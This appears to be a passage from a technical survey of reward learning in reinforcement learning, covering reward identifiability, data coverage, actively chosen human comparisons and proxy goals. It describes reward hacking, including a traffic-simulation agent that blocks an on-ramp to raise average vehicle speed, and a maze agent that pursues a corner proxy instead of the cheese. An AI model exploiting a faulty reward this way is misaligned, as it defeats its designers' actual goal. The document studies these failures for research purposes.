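The factor κ measures how little information a person's answer gives when one run is much better than the other. A person will nearly always choose the better run, whether it is better by 8 or by 10. If the total reward of a run is at most 1, κ is about 5. If the total can reach 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound on the number of comparisons is 19 million times as large. Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by asking people to compare two actions in the same state, since one action rarely changes the total by much. People then have to judge how well the best policy could do after each action.

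Coverage can also make up for a lack of expert demonstrations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator states how far from optimal they are, which rules out some rewards. One of the paper's guarantees requires the demonstrations to cover the environment well enough, but does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal.

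### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Even unlimited answers may fit more than one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so shaping doesn't change the difference in total reward between two runs that start in the same state.

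Redistribution changes how the reward depends on an action's outcome without changing the average reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states gives the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits |
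| Demonstrations by an agent that sometimes errs, but less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping, redistribution and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least all of the above for noisy comparisons, and the scale of the reward |
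| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more about reward than perfect ones. Under a logistic model of choice, if a person prefers one run to another 73% of the time, the difference in total reward is 1, and if they prefer it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. A person who never errs reveals only the order, which may not be enough to choose between uncertain outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and either 1.5 or 3. The order is the same in both cases, but an even chance of the best or worst outcome is better than a certain 1 only if the best is worth 3. The advantage of noise depends on having unlimited data and on people erring exactly as the model assumes.

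Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the same environment, because the rewards that remain possible have the same optimal policies. It matters when the environment changes. If the action with two outcomes later leads to the first outcome 90% of the time, a reward of 1 for each outcome still averages 1, but a reward of 2 for the first and 0 for the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on the next state, data that allow redistribution place essentially no limit on the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed.

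The unreachable transitions matter most for telling the goal from a proxy. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, neither demonstrations nor comparisons of whole runs can determine the reward for mazes with the cheese elsewhere. What the agent learns about those mazes then depends on how its learning algorithm generalizes. Demonstrations from an optimal agent can also leave the reward undetermined in states that are easy to reach, because the demonstrator may never visit them.

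Designers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting data in several environments. *CRED* (2026) adjusts the environment so that candidate rewards lead to different behaviour, and asks people to compare the results. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) asks people to compare pairs of imagined runs on which candidate rewards disagree. Many of these runs may be physically impossible, but the answers can still help determine the reward's feature weights. People can therefore judge a state that no agent has reached, as long as the designers can describe it.

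All these results assume that the designers interpret the evidence correctly. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assuming the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a related mistake, in which the algorithm treats people's praise for progress as the goal itself. The agent may then return to the same intermediate step forever.

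### A small average error can hide a large mistake

A learned reward can be almost perfect on the data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose an agent can stay in any of 1,000 states, and the best state has a true reward of 0.9. The learned reward is exact everywhere except in one state, where it is 1 although the true reward is 0. If the data cover all the states equally, the average error is only 0.001. But the agent goes to the state with the error and stays there, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.9.

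Better coverage limits this damage. Suppose no policy visits any state more than C times as often as it appears in the data, and the average size of the error on the data is e. The learned reward's estimate of any policy's average reward is then off by at most Ce. As with errors in the estimated transitions, the regret is at most twice that, 2Ce. In this example C is 1,000, so the designers would have to reduce the average error below 0.00005 to guarantee a regret below 0.1.

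The required accuracy is unattainable when coverage is poor. In the example of the door that rarely opens, an agent that seeks the garden reaches it 10¹⁹ times as often as one that maximizes the Shannon entropy of the final state. If the entropy-maximizing agent collects the data, a completely wrong reward for the garden has practically no effect on the average error.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model can be accurate on average, yet training on it pushes the language model towards answers the reward model overrates. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model did not always produce the best language model. A reward model that gave very similar scores to different answers could also hold training back.

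A more demanding test of a learned reward is to train a new policy on it from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that this retraining can fail even when the policy trained alongside the reward did well. How badly it fails can depend on which runs are in the reward's training data. A new policy makes different mistakes as it learns, so it may enter states that the original policy had stopped visiting.

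### Asking where the candidate rewards disagree

When human answers are hard to get, learning the reward equally well everywhere wastes them. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) choose questions that help to decide between policies. Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, draws several rewards from it, and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, and asks the question expected to give the most information about that difference.

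The state-visitation distribution determines which questions matter. If the two policies have distributions d₁ and d₂, the difference in their average rewards is

Σₛ (d₁(s) − d₂(s)) r(s).

If both policies visit a state equally often, that state adds nothing to the sum. In the paper's example, a robot can collect some of four foods but does not know which ones a person likes. Both plausible routes include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

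In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the agent could ask for ratings of 20 clips. The regret was 2.4 with IDRL, 11.8 with randomly chosen clips and 13.3 with clips chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward as a whole. IDRL found a better policy without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. IDRL also learned faster on average across eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, although random questions worked better on a few. It took about 80 hours of computing per run instead of 20, because it also had to train the candidate policies.

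Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, apply a similar idea to language models. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and 100 versions of the reward model predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm selects the pair on which the predictions vary most for comparison. In experiments where a larger model simulated the human choices, this method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the language model after every batch of answers. The method can compare only answers that the current model produces, so it does not replace exploration.

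Uncertainty about an expert's next action can be a misleading guide to which demonstrations to request. In one earlier method, the agent requests demonstrations where that action is hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that where two actions are equally good, the expert stays unpredictable however much the agent knows, so the agent may keep requesting demonstrations there and learn nothing.

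Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find a similar problem in methods that favour answers whose reward might be high. Suppose answer A is the best, but the algorithm is unsure how B and C compare with A, so it tries B and C more often. Because it draws both answers in each comparison from the same policy, it keeps comparing B with C and learns nothing about A. In their example, there is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.02, that is about 10²¹ rounds. They propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay, but only in a simplified setting without states or prompts.

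Directed questions save the most effort when designers have a good list of candidate rewards and need to solve one task. If each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining rewards, ten answers are enough to choose among 1,000. If the last two candidates disagree on only 1% of comparisons, it takes an average of 100 random questions to find one that separates them. Undirected exploration makes more sense when running the agent takes few resources and the same data will serve many tasks. REGIME's recorded runs, for instance, can be used for any reward that is linear in the features. IDRL's questions suit one task in one environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the resulting reward may not generalize well to others.

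### When the true goal is not on the list

A directed method can fail completely if the intended goal is missing from its candidates. Suppose the candidates for the mouse are "go to the corner" and "go to the top wall", but the designers want it to find cheese. The method will query places along the wall, where the candidates differ. Both candidates rank an empty corner above cheese in the middle of the maze, so the method will not query that pair, even though the answer would contradict them both. Bayes' rule cannot correct the omission, because a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. An ensemble of neural networks has no explicit list of candidates, but its members can all make the same mistake if they were trained on the same narrow data.

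The designers could reserve some questions for randomly chosen behaviour, but this helps only if the proxy fails often enough. If 5% of the questions are random and 1% of random comparisons would expose the proxy, about one question in 2,000 will expose it. With 1,400 questions, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

Another approach is to train an agent on the suspected proxy and see where it goes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written reward, ask people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and learn a correction to the reward. They then train on the corrected reward and repeat the process. In their traffic simulation, for example, the original reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the agent learned to block an on-ramp so that slower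 cars could not join the motorway. The agent finds this behavior by maximizing the faulty reward, so nobody has to anticipate it.

The method matched or beat all the alternatives in four simulated environments, usually with far fewer comparisons, even when the reference policy was random. However, the answers to the comparisons were simulated, and each test had only three runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that comparing these two policies may not always be enough to find the best one. The method also can reveal a proxy only if pursuing it leads to visibly bad behaviour in the training environment. Pursuing "go to the corner" does not if the cheese is always in the corner during training.

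### Training the policy on the evidence

Knowing the correct reward does not ensure that the agent pursues it. In a small environment, a planner can calculate the best action separately for each state, so a correct reward gives the correct behaviour even in rare states. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, and training changes those weights mostly to suit the common states. The mouse trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues received the correct reward in every maze, but it still learned to go to the corner when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

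Once the designers know where the goal and the proxy disagree, they can train on those states more often. For example, raising the share of mazes that separate the two from 1% to 30% makes the average penalty for following the proxy 30 times as large, so training is much more likely to correct that behavior. The designers can also use stored exploration data for this if they relabel it with the new reward, as PEBBLE does, and sample the important transitions often enough.

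Telling the goal from the proxy requires a reward that is correct in those states. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that hand-written rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. If so, extra training there would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.
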